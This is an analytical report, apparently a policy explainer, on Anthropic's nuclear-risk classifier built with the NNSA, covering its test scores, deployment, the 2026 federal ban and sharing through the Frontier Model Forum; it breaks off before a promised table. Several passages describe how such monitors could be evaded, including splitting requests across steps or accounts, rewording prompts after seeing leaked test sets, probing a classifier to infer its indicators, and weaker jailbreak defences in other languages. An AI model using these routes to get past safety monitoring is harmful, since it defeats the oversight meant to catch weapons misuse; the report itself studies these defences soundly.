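# Anthropic's plan to share its nuclear classifier through the Frontier Model Forum

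## What Anthropic pledged, and where its partnership with the NNSA stands

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced a tool for spotting dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. It had built the tool with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. Anthropic also said it would share the approach with other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), the industry body in which leading AI companies work together on safety and security.

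Anthropic wrote, "We will share our approach with the Frontier Model Forum," and said it did so "in hopes that this partnership can serve as a blueprint" for any developer that wants to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Anthropic can keep the pledge on its own by giving the Forum an account of what it did, even if no second classifier is ever built. For the hope to be fulfilled, a rival company would have to want the safeguard, and the NNSA would need the staff and the will to go through the process again.

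Even the half that Anthropic promised is vague. Anthropic set no date, named no format and did not say whether anyone outside the Forum would see the result. Sharing an "approach" need not include sharing the software or the list of warning signs from which Anthropic built it. Anthropic presented the partnership as the blueprint, so a developer who follows it gets a way of working with a government agency but still has to do the work itself.

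Anthropic went a little further in a longer technical post on the same project. "We're making these resources available," it wrote, so that other leading AI companies could build similar safeguards if they chose. This statement is in the present tense, while the pledge is in the future tense, but the passage doesn't list the resources. The post describes several things that might qualify: the NNSA's risk indicators (signs that separate concerning nuclear conversations from benign ones), the artificial test prompts, the classifier and the procedure that connects them. Readers of the post receive only the procedure. The NNSA wrote the indicators at a classification level that allowed it to share them with Anthropic's team, and Anthropic did not say whether it may give them to a third company. The cautious reading is that "resources" is just another word for the approach.

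The intended audience is also unclear. Anthropic wrote of "any AI developer" in the pledge and of "other leading AI companies" in the passage on resources. The Forum's members are large firms, and if it shares Anthropic's account only with them, small developers will not benefit.

### Why a company needs the agency

A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories. Anthropic compares its nuclear classifier to an email spam filter, which labels messages; what happens to them afterwards is a separate decision. The classifier labels content "concerning" or "benign", and was right about 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The sorting is hard because the same physics applies to reactors and bombs, and a nuclear engineering student, a hospital physicist and someone who wants a weapon may ask similar questions.

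For most kinds of misuse, a company can work out for itself which answers are dangerous, but the knowledge needed to do this for nuclear weapons is secret. A tester has to know whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct to tell whether it is dangerous, and the people who know that work for the government and are not allowed to explain it to a software company.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the company's own virology tests, trials in which people attempted tasks with and without the model's help, and sessions with outside experts in biodefence. By contrast, Anthropic runs no internal evaluations of nuclear and radiological risk. The NNSA does that testing and keeps the detailed results, giving Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic, for its part, had to protect its users' data and could not simply hand their conversations to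 a national security agency.

Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes the NNSA, Anthropic's partner, as a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy. The agency is mainly responsible for the nuclear stockpile, but Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for it about testing Claude, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. The department's national laboratories, which have much of the country's weapons expertise, also worked on the classifier.

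Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year, although Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* lists all six as co-founders. The Forum exists so that competitors can share what they know about the risks of their most capable models, and its website lists nuclear risk among its workstreams. It can distribute a description of Anthropic's method, but it cannot provide anyone with both a security clearance and a knowledge of warhead design. Every developer that wants to repeat the arrangement therefore needs the NNSA itself, so the state of the agency's relations with Anthropic, its first partner, matters to the rest of the industry.

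### From red teaming to a classifier

The partnership began as a testing programme. In April 2024, NNSA staff started red teaming Claude, which means trying to make it misbehave, in this case by revealing information useful for building a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the programme public that November. The pilot ran through February 2025 and tested Claude 3 Sonnet, then its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, had operated in a top secret environment.

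Anthropic wrote in its 2025 announcement that its partnership with the NNSA began in April 2024, but in the Opus 4.6 card it described a formal partnership since February 2024. The earlier date may refer to an agreement and the later one to the first tests, but Anthropic has not explained the difference.

Anthropic disclosed none of the testers' results in 2024, and it stated in the Opus 4.6 card that it does not publish them. It did tell Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The August 2025 pledge is narrower, covering an approach but not findings.

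The partnership survived the change of president, though Axios had wondered in 2024 whether such partnerships would. Anthropic says it and the NNSA began developing safeguards together after a year of red teaming. If that year began in April 2024, only about four months passed between the start of the joint work and the announcement, all under the new administration. By then Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other defences.

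### The directive of February 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order stemmed from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted use. The dispute did not involve the nuclear classifier, but the order also applied to the NNSA.

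Accounts differ on how quickly federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most had to stop at once and that only the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that agencies in general had six months. Depending on which account is right, the NNSA either had to break off a test midway or had until late August to finish it.

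The NNSA answered Salem by email, and Salem published the answer on 6 March. A spokesperson wrote that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The quoted statement does not mention the classifier or the red teaming, and no outcome of the review is public.

Anthropic could keep running the classifier under the order, because it does so itself, on conversations with its own customers, and no agency has to use Anthropic's technology for that to continue. The order is more likely to affect red teaming, because NNSA staff cannot test Claude without running it, which on a literal reading is a use of Anthropic's technology. If the agency stopped testing, the classifier would still work from the indicators it already had. But Anthropic would lose the government's judgement of newer models and the agency's check on any new version of the classifier,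 and that loss would grow with every release.

By June, the administration had been rebuffed over the ban and was giving agencies no guidance, while the agencies pressed for access to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line of models (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, 2026). On 27 August, federal district judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), she did not think the administration's security concerns were sincere, partly because the government was using Mythos itself.

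But a month later, an appeals court ruled against Anthropic on a related question. It voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling concerns military contracts. The NNSA makes the military's warheads but belongs to the Department of Energy, where the mood was friendlier. The department's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude, which the department had first bought in 2024.

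On October 8th Anthropic committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships* page. The programme uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page. Later that month Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, to give government customers a 40% discount.

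These deals make it unlikely that the Department of Energy still treats Anthropic as off limits, but they are weak evidence about whether the nuclear work has resumed. The department can take Anthropic's money for science and buy its chatbot at a discount without bringing weapons experts back to a secure room to attack the company's newest model.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic also discussed the partnership in its system card for Opus 4.6, published about three weeks before the directive. System cards are the long reports on abilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes with each major model. In a short section on nuclear and radiological risk, Anthropic named the NNSA and described the partnership as ongoing, with results that contributed to "targeted safety measures". The section did not include scores or a judgement of how dangerous the model was in this field.

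Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, no longer has that section. It has the heading "CB evaluations", for chemical and biological, where the Opus card had "CBRN", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", and that CBRN was among the areas they tested. It did not name the government organisations in that passage. They may have included the NNSA, or the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier Claude models.

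Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, has chapters on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear ones. Anthropic's list of new classifiers for the release of Fable 5 covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. The nuclear classifier dates from 2025, so its absence from a list of new classifiers means little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has the same structure and also lacks a nuclear section.

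The dates suggest that the NNSA disappeared from the headings because Anthropic had changed its own policy, not because of the president's directive. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. Under the old version, the threshold for serious concern was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make any of the four kinds of CBRN weapon. The new thresholds are for chemical and biological weapons, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes. The Mythos Preview card was the first that Anthropic wrote under the new policy, and its headings follow the new thresholds. The directive came on 27 February, so Anthropic had almost certainly settled the policy before it knew of the ban.

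The nuclear section of the Opus card was thin, but it gave a dated, model-specific statement that the NNSA was evaluating Claude. The later cards lack that section, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the partnership continues or ended in March. It is not public whether the NNSA tests Anthropic's current models. A developer hoping to repeat the arrangement would have to ask the agency directly whether it is still taking partners.

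## How the classifier was built and tested, and what another developer would need

Anthropic and the NNSA built and launched the classifier in seven steps. The table lists them in order, with a judgement on whether another developer could repeat each one from a written account.

| Step | Who did the work | Could another developer do it from a document? |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming in a secure environment | NNSA staff, on Anthropic's models | No |
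| List of risk indicators | NNSA | No, unless the agency lets the existing list circulate |
| Classifier built from the list | Anthropic | Yes, once it has a list |
| Synthetic test prompts | Anthropic, working from NNSA examples | The method yes, the examples no |
| Check of the results | NNSA | No |
| Revision | Anthropic, on NNSA feedback | Only with the feedback |
| Deployment on a percentage of traffic | Anthropic | Yes |

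An Anthropic spokesperson said that other companies could easily implement the tool, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. That is a fair claim about the software, but not about the steps that depend on the agency's knowledge.

### Red teaming and the risk indicators

Axios reported in 2024 that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services for the red teaming. Presumably, Anthropic needed Amazon to host Claude on computers cleared for secret work. Another developer would need a similar partner.

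A second developer may not have to repeat the red teaming, because the NNSA has already used what it learned to write the list of risk indicators. People who want a bomb probably ask any chatbot much the same questions, so indicators drawn from tests of Claude should work fairly well for a rival's model. The rival would still not know how much its own model could reveal. But a company that only wanted a monitor could start from the list and save most of the 16 months between the first tests and the announcement.

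Anthropic did not give the classification level of the NNSA's list, which another developer would need to know. If the list is unclassified, the NNSA could send it to any company it trusts. If Anthropic's staff needed security clearances to read it, the other developer's staff would need them too.

The law makes it awkward for a company to write its own list from open sources. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, a doctrine known as "born secret". *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

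If a company's physicists described dangerous answers in detail, the company might end up in the same position. A vaguer list would probably be safe and would catch careless users, but nobody at the company could tell whether it caught the questions that matter. So a developer needs both the NNSA's expertise and its authority to rule that a text is safe to share.

### How the synthetic prompts got around the secrecy

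Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels queries in real time. Anthropic has not said whether they trained a model on examples or gave an existing model the list as instructions. Either method is ordinary work for a company that makes language models.

Testing the classifier was harder, because it required conversations whose correct labels were already known. User privacy ruled out using real conversations with Claude, and the NNSA could not share everything it knew about what a dangerous conversation looks like because some of that information was secret.

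Made-up conversations solved both problems. The NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop), some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments and repeated the process.

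The NNSA could give its verdict on a prompt without explaining it. A single verdict reveals very little, but a company that collected enough of them could work out roughly what the agency considers acceptable. This may be one reason for the agency to be selective about partners.

Another developer can copy the method from Anthropic's description but would still need the agency to provide the starting examples and do the check. The developer might also ask Anthropic for the prompts. They contain no classified information or user data, so they should be easier to share than anything else in the project, and a common set would let companies compare their classifiers. The companies would have to keep the set private, since anyone who saw it could practise wording prompts to avoid being flagged.

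Anthropic wrote that the hardest part of the project was bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, not the technical work. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, heard similar complaints in February 2026, when it brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), several speakers said that AI developers and nuclear specialists do not yet share a language, assumptions or incentives. They were talking mainly about AI in military nuclear systems, but one resulting proposal, to create permanent channels for sharing information between developers, government and the national laboratories, would help here too. The next developer would then not have to negotiate its own terms from scratch.

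### What the test scores mean

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2% benign. It flagged none of the benign prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios at first reported the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.

Anthropic did not publish the share of prompts that were harmful, but it can be calculated from the scores. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, so an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 were benign.

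Eighty benign conversations is a small sample on which to base a claim of no false positives. If the classifier's true false positive rate is *f*, its chance of flagging none of the 80 is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 3.7%. The perfect score is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 3.7%. By a similar calculation, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

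Both ranges are probably too narrow. The calculation treats each prompt as an independent trial, but Anthropic generated its prompts from a common stock of examples. Anthropic also tested and revised the classifier over several rounds, and it has not disclosed whether the final scores came from prompts kept out of the earlier rounds. If they didn't, the classifier was partly tuned to the prompts used to score it. Axios reported that Anthropic also trained the classifier on the synthetic prompts, which would tune it to them even more closely, but Anthropic describes them only as a means of validation.

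A bigger problem is that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. The following example uses assumed figures, none of them from Anthropic. If 10 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were harmful and the false positive rate were 1%, well within the range consistent with the test results, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the harmful conversations. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer would read more than a hundred flagged conversations for each harmful one. At a false positive rate of 3.7%, it would flag about 3,700 harmless conversations.

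In this example, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for false flags to be no more common than true ones. A developer would need about 30,000 benign prompts to show this, even with no false positives, as in Anthropic's test. Benign prompts are easier to produce than harmful ones, because a university nuclear engineering department could write or check many of them without classified information. A developer who repeats the procedure should reverse Anthropic's proportions and make most of the test prompts benign.

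### What happened in deployment

Anthropic found that its users' conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the test data, but judged that the classifier still performed well. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier produced false positives by flagging some users' conversations that were only about those events.

Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, which reviews multiple flagged conversations together. A question about a country's bomb programme may look odd by itself, but if dozens of similar questions came in the same week, people were probably following the news.

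A second stage like this keeps the number of false flags manageable when real cases are rare. If it cleared 99 of every 100 false flags, which is also an assumed figure, the 1,000 in the example would fall to 10. It could also clear a genuine case by mistake. Anthropic has not published how often it clears false flags or genuine cases. If another developer copied the classifier without the second stage, its reviewers would spend most of their time on false flags.

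The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were doing routine tests and did not know it was running. In one respect this is better evidence than the synthetic test, since nobody had written these prompts with the classifier in mind. But the testers weren't trying to evade it, as a real offender might. This is also the only correct detection that Anthropic described, and the company did not say how many conversations the classifier had flagged or how many of the flags were right.

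Attempts at nuclear misuse may be rare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists all seven of the report's harm areas, which include conventional weapons and biological misuse but nothing nuclear. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and might well withhold a nuclear one, so this is only weak evidence that attempts are rare.

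Once the classifier is deployed, the company has to review real conversations, and the NNSA can't easily help. The agency checked the labels on invented prompts, but the privacy rule that made those prompts necessary also covers real conversations, so Anthropic had to decide for itself that the chats about the Middle East were harmless. Those were easy to judge, but a conversation full of technical detail needs a reviewer at the company who understands the subject. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was hiring analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm in July 2026. Another developer should expect to hire similar analysts, even with the NNSA's help.

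### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. In a WIRED passage quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

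The red teaming is open to doubt for the same reason. If the model held no secrets, failing to extract any would have taught testers little about whether their questions were good or whether the safeguards would hold in a model that knew more. Any indicators they based on those sessions would also be doubtful. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without the NNSA's detailed results.

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it wrote that as models become more capable, it needs to keep watching whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. Anthropic was not answering Khlaaf, but this would be a reason to build the classifier early even if Khlaaf were right about the Claude of 2025.

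Her premise is also weaker than it looks. Phillips had no access to secrets either, and the government still classified what he put together from public sources. A model that can gather and reason about such sources might do something similar. But a paper design is far from a working weapon, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) treats access to nuclear material, not knowledge, as the main obstacle for a malicious actor.

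The classifier sorts conversations and does not measure what Claude knows. Someone who spends an evening asking for help with a bomb is worth noticing even if every answer is useless. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strong against the claim that the classifier stops Claude from giving away weapon secrets, but much weaker against using it to find people who are looking for them.

Khlaaf also worries about what happens when AI companies do get hold of sensitive nuclear data. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) mainly criticizes the use of AI to write licensing documents for nuclear plants. Microsoft's proposals for this call for current data on specific projects as well as old licensing files. A model trained on such data would carry traces of it, which attackers might extract. Guerra and Khlaaf think AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their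 misuse. They also argue that attackers can always find a way past a model's guardrails. Anthropic's test can't show whether that is true of the classifier, because Anthropic says the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges.

Khlaaf's two objections are consistent. If the secrets stay out of the companies and their models, there is little for a classifier to protect. But as the companies take in more nuclear data for other purposes, it becomes less safe to assume that a model has no secrets to reveal, and the case for a classifier gets stronger.

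As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the classifier required a list, some example prompts and feedback from the government agency, which is much less than the licensing proposals would require from the government. But each additional company that receives the list is another place it could leak from. A leaked list probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it would show a careful person which questions to avoid.

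## What the Forum has done on nuclear and other CBRN risks

The Forum can pass knowledge between companies by publishing a document for everyone or by circulating material privately among its members under an agreement they signed in March 2025. Anthropic didn't specify which method it had in mind for the nuclear classifier, and outsiders can check only what the Forum publishes.

The Forum has five workstreams: biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, the security of AI systems themselves, and companies' frameworks for managing severe risks. The nuclear workstream seems to be the newest, since the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) has chapters on the other four subjects but none on nuclear risk.

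By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs. Five were about biology and none was specifically about nuclear risk. The Forum had published only a short research update on nuclear risk, in January. Its documents usually describe industry practice rather than one company's, and *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on testing models for dangerous abilities, says so explicitly. A Forum report could therefore describe Anthropic's procedure as an "emerging practice" without naming Anthropic, and someone checking on the pledge might not recognise it.

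### What members may exchange

All six members signed the agreement, which is voluntary. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with CBRN weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all limited to safety and security. They include improving systems that detect misuse, strengthening safeguards and designing safety tests. Competitors who share technical information risk breaking antitrust law and giving away trade secrets, so the Forum built legal and technical protections against both.

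All three kinds of information are about dangers, so on a strict reading Anthropic's classifier, which is a defence, might not qualify. In practice, members seem to have read the agreement broadly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, they have exchanged safety protocols as well as vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, which can serve harmless or harmful ends, and datasets for testing the answers. These resources are close to what Anthropic promised for nuclear questions, but the Forum mentions them only for biology and cybersecurity.

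### Which parts of Anthropic's approach could travel this way

Anthropic has already published most of the method, which is the easiest part to share. A private exchange would be useful for sharing what Anthropic left out, such as how many real conversations the classifier flags, how many of those flags are wrong, and how long it took to agree on terms with the NNSA. The agreement lets Anthropic share these details confidentially with competitors.

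The risk indicators are harder to share, because the NNSA wrote them and an agreement among companies can't replace the agency's permission. The Forum is exploring ways to share information with governments, so the NNSA might one day supply them directly. Even then, a company might not be able to show them to all its staff. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that US export controls may restrict who can handle CBRN test prompts and the technical content behind them. The Forum's members employ people in many countries, and Google's AI lab, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

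The synthetic test prompts would fit the agreement well because safety testing is a permitted use, and the biological and cyber datasets are a precedent. The main danger is contamination. If the prompts leak into companies' training data, a model may score well only because it was trained on them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends protecting test sets and regularly replacing their contents.

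Another problem is that most public CBRN tests are in English, and models' safeguards can be weaker in other languages. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and found that protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest safeguard, especially outside English. The Forum doesn't yet know whether such failures come from the models, the classifiers around them, or both. A company that received Anthropic's prompts would have to test its own classifier in every language that matters to it, and each translator or translation service it used could also leak the prompts.

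The Forum wants to host and distribute safety tools, including some too sensitive to publish, so it could in principle distribute the classifier itself. But if Anthropic built the classifier by giving the indicators to an existing model as instructions, sharing it would also reveal the list of indicators. If Anthropic trained a separate model instead, a recipient could still work out much of the list by trying thousands of prompts and seeing which ones the model flagged. Either way, Anthropic would probably need the NNSA's consent.

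### Biology is further along

The Forum's biological work shows what a mature nuclear workstream might produce. It includes briefs on how to test models for biological risk, which abilities should trigger stronger protection, and how much of the test results to publish. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum also describes its support for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark developers can run on their models. The Forum has published no nuclear equivalent of any of these.

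The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) sorts defences by what they do. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse, monitor its use, restrict who may use it, or help others strengthen defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders. Every member's safety framework includes automated monitoring, but only some include specially trained classifiers.

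The taxonomy also lists weaknesses, most of which would apply to a nuclear classifier. A user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts, and a filter may block many legitimate scientific questions. Anthropic's practice of reviewing flagged conversations together should help with false flags, but it would help less against a user who splits a request well enough that no piece is flagged.

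The Forum also raises the possibility of monitoring instead of refusing, since a refusal may push a malicious user towards methods that are harder to see. This is an argument for using a classifier to monitor conversations without necessarily stopping them.

A year later, the Forum turned from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with outside tools. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers agents that operate specialised biological software. The paper raises the concern that agents will let less skilled people use such software and help experts design worse threats than they could alone. It also argues that monitoring agents requires different systems from monitoring chatbots, because the warning signs may be scattered across tool calls, program code and data access.

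A developer who now copies the nuclear classifier as Anthropic described it in 2025 would also want test cases with agents, because an agent working through a long technical task may produce few exchanges that resemble Anthropic's test conversations.

### Chemical risk has no workstream of its own

The Forum's main document on chemical risk is *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI*, a letter from December 2024. In it, the Forum answered questions from the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), about AI models that specialise in chemistry or biology. The Forum drew on its biology workstream, and most of the examples are biological. One of the few points that clearly applies to chemistry is a call to test models' knowledge of how to get round restrictions on controlled substances.

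In the letter, the Forum also encouraged the institute's parent agency to explore sharing lessons with the Department of Energy on testing scientific AI models. So eight months before Anthropic's announcement, the Forum saw the department as a source of testing expertise, though not specifically on nuclear weapons.

### The Vienna meetings

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the workstream aims to build a shared understanding of nuclear and radiological threats, how to test models for them, and how to reduce the risk. It also aims to identify research priorities.

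The Forum's main partner has been the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation founded in 2010 by the Austrian foreign ministry and an American research centre. The two brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together online in July and October 2025. On 2 December they held a half-day meeting in Vienna, followed by a panel discussion. Participants in both December events could share what was said but not who said it.

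VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025) lists panel speakers from the Forum, the Austrian Institute of Technology, Interpol and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but none from the NNSA or an AI developer. The speakers discussed the security of nuclear plants and materials, and agreed that the fields of AI and nuclear security needed a common vocabulary. The published summary doesn't mention Anthropic's classifier.

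The Center's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), came out the same month. Lackner and Kara present it as independent research from workshops that the Forum funded, but the Center's account of the December panel lists Zaheed Kara as the Forum's AI safety manager. The report and the Forum's research update of 30 January 2026 also draw on the same discussions, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

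### Why the Forum studied theft and sabotage

Lackner and Kara start by noting that AI companies have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones, perhaps because the companies think they can't make much progress without nuclear expertise and classified information. Anthropic faced the same obstacle and turned to the NNSA, while the Forum and the Center chose a question they could study without classified information.

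They reason that a group without state backing probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon. It might manage a crude one using public information, but it would still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments and operators protect with guards and barriers. The main obstacle is therefore access to material rather than knowledge. The useful question is whether AI could help someone steal the material, or sabotage a nuclear plant and cause a large release of radiation, which doesn't require a weapon.

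Lackner and Kara focus on the category of material that leads most directly to a crude weapon, which an international treaty defines as starting at 2 kilograms of plutonium. They leave out other highly radioactive materials to keep the project manageable. That excludes the theft of a radioactive source for a "dirty bomb", even though the workstream's stated aims include radiological threats.

The experts thought AI would help attackers most in choosing a target and planning the attack, because it can process public documents that are too numerous and technical for most people. They expected it to help less with the attack itself, since attackers would probably still need physical access to the most dangerous sites. Some experts pointed out that older software can also search large amounts of data, so it was unclear how much the newest models add.

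The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the January research update, reaches much the same conclusion. It describes AI as a possible accelerant of existing threats and suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may matter more than focusing on model capabilities.

This is a good argument about terrorists, but it doesn't settle whether a classifier for weapons questions is worth having. A government with its own reactors or enrichment plants may already have material but lack parts of the design. Producing material rather than stealing it also takes a great deal of technical knowledge. The Vienna discussions left aside these reasons for the NNSA to watch for weapons questions.

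Even for terrorists, the argument shows only that one barrier is stronger than the other. The Frontier Model Forum explains that nuclear security relies on "defence in depth", in which several independent barriers protect the same target. By that logic, a classifier could be a useful extra barrier.

### How this differs from Anthropic's classifier

The research update mentions classifiers once, giving "implementing classifiers to flag keywords" as an example of a possible safeguard and linking to Anthropic's technical post. It doesn't discuss the NNSA partnership, the risk indicators or the test results. The description also understates the work, since a simple keyword filter would flag much of the material in a nuclear engineering course.

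Anthropic's classifier is meant to detect talk of nuclear weapons, but someone planning a theft may never mention one. They would ask about a building, its staff or its suppliers, and their questions could resemble those of a journalist, a local campaigner or a security contractor. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is hard to find nuclear knowledge related to theft and sabotage that is harmful by itself, because the risks resemble those for other critical infrastructure. A classifier for this area would therefore probably produce more false positives than Anthropic's.

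A single agency could not easily write the list of warning signs for attacks on nuclear facilities, because the relevant secrets belong to operators and regulators in many countries and differ from one plant to the next. A developer would need the NNSA's help to cover weapons questions and a much wider group of partners to cover attacks on facilities as well.

The Forum's plans do resemble Anthropic's method, though. It may design tests that use no sensitive or classified information, and it thinks nuclear security experts can describe credible threats to AI developers without revealing the details. The NNSA did much the same with its risk indicators. The update doesn't make this connection or give a date for the tests.

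### Who should act, and the problem of open-weight models

Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear security community share responsibility, but that most of it will fall on the nuclear side. In their view, developers should stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive parts of a facility. But developers can't foresee every route to an attack on every plant, so regulators and operators will have to assume that attackers have AI. That may mean reconsidering how much information about nuclear sites should be public. The report recommends regular informal meetings between the two communities, where participants could share sensitive information without being quoted by name.

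Open-weight models are a large part of the reason. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and remove its safeguards. Some developers may not add adequate safeguards to begin with.

Open-weight models limit any plan to spread the nuclear classifier. Anthropic can monitor Claude because conversations with it pass through systems Anthropic controls. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on someone else's computer, and users can delete any classifier that comes with the model. So even if every Forum member adopted the classifier for its own services, a determined person could switch to an open-weight model. Adoption would still be worthwhile as long as the monitored models were clearly better, or if the people asking dangerous questions were careless.

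### Whether the approach was shared

No public record appears to show that Anthropic has shared its approach through the Forum, or that another company has adopted it. The nuclear workstream's page links to an Axios story that reported the sharing plan, but the link shows only that the Forum knew of the announcement. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes its latest shared tool, which is for cybersecurity.

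Anthropic may have briefed the other members in the autumn of 2025 without anyone announcing it. The Frontier Model Forum says it releases material on nuclear risks only after careful review by experts, and the information-sharing agreement lets members exchange information in confidence. A briefing would have taken little work, as the method was already written up.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page has the same rule about careful review, but the Forum has still published five briefs on biology and disclosed that members worked together on biological prompts. It could say as much about nuclear prompts without revealing anything dangerous, which weakens secrecy as an explanation for its silence. That silence is some evidence that any sharing was limited to a description of the method.

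## What other AI developers have arranged with governments

A developer doesn't have to wait for Anthropic or the Forum before approaching the government. But its arrangement would match Anthropic's only if it passed four tests:

1. A government body with nuclear expertise tests the developer's model.
2. That body gives the developer a list of risk indicators.
3. The developer builds a monitor from the list.
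4. The government checks how well the monitor works.

In the table, "no" means the developer has described doing the step some other way. "Not public" means the documents discussed below don't answer the question.

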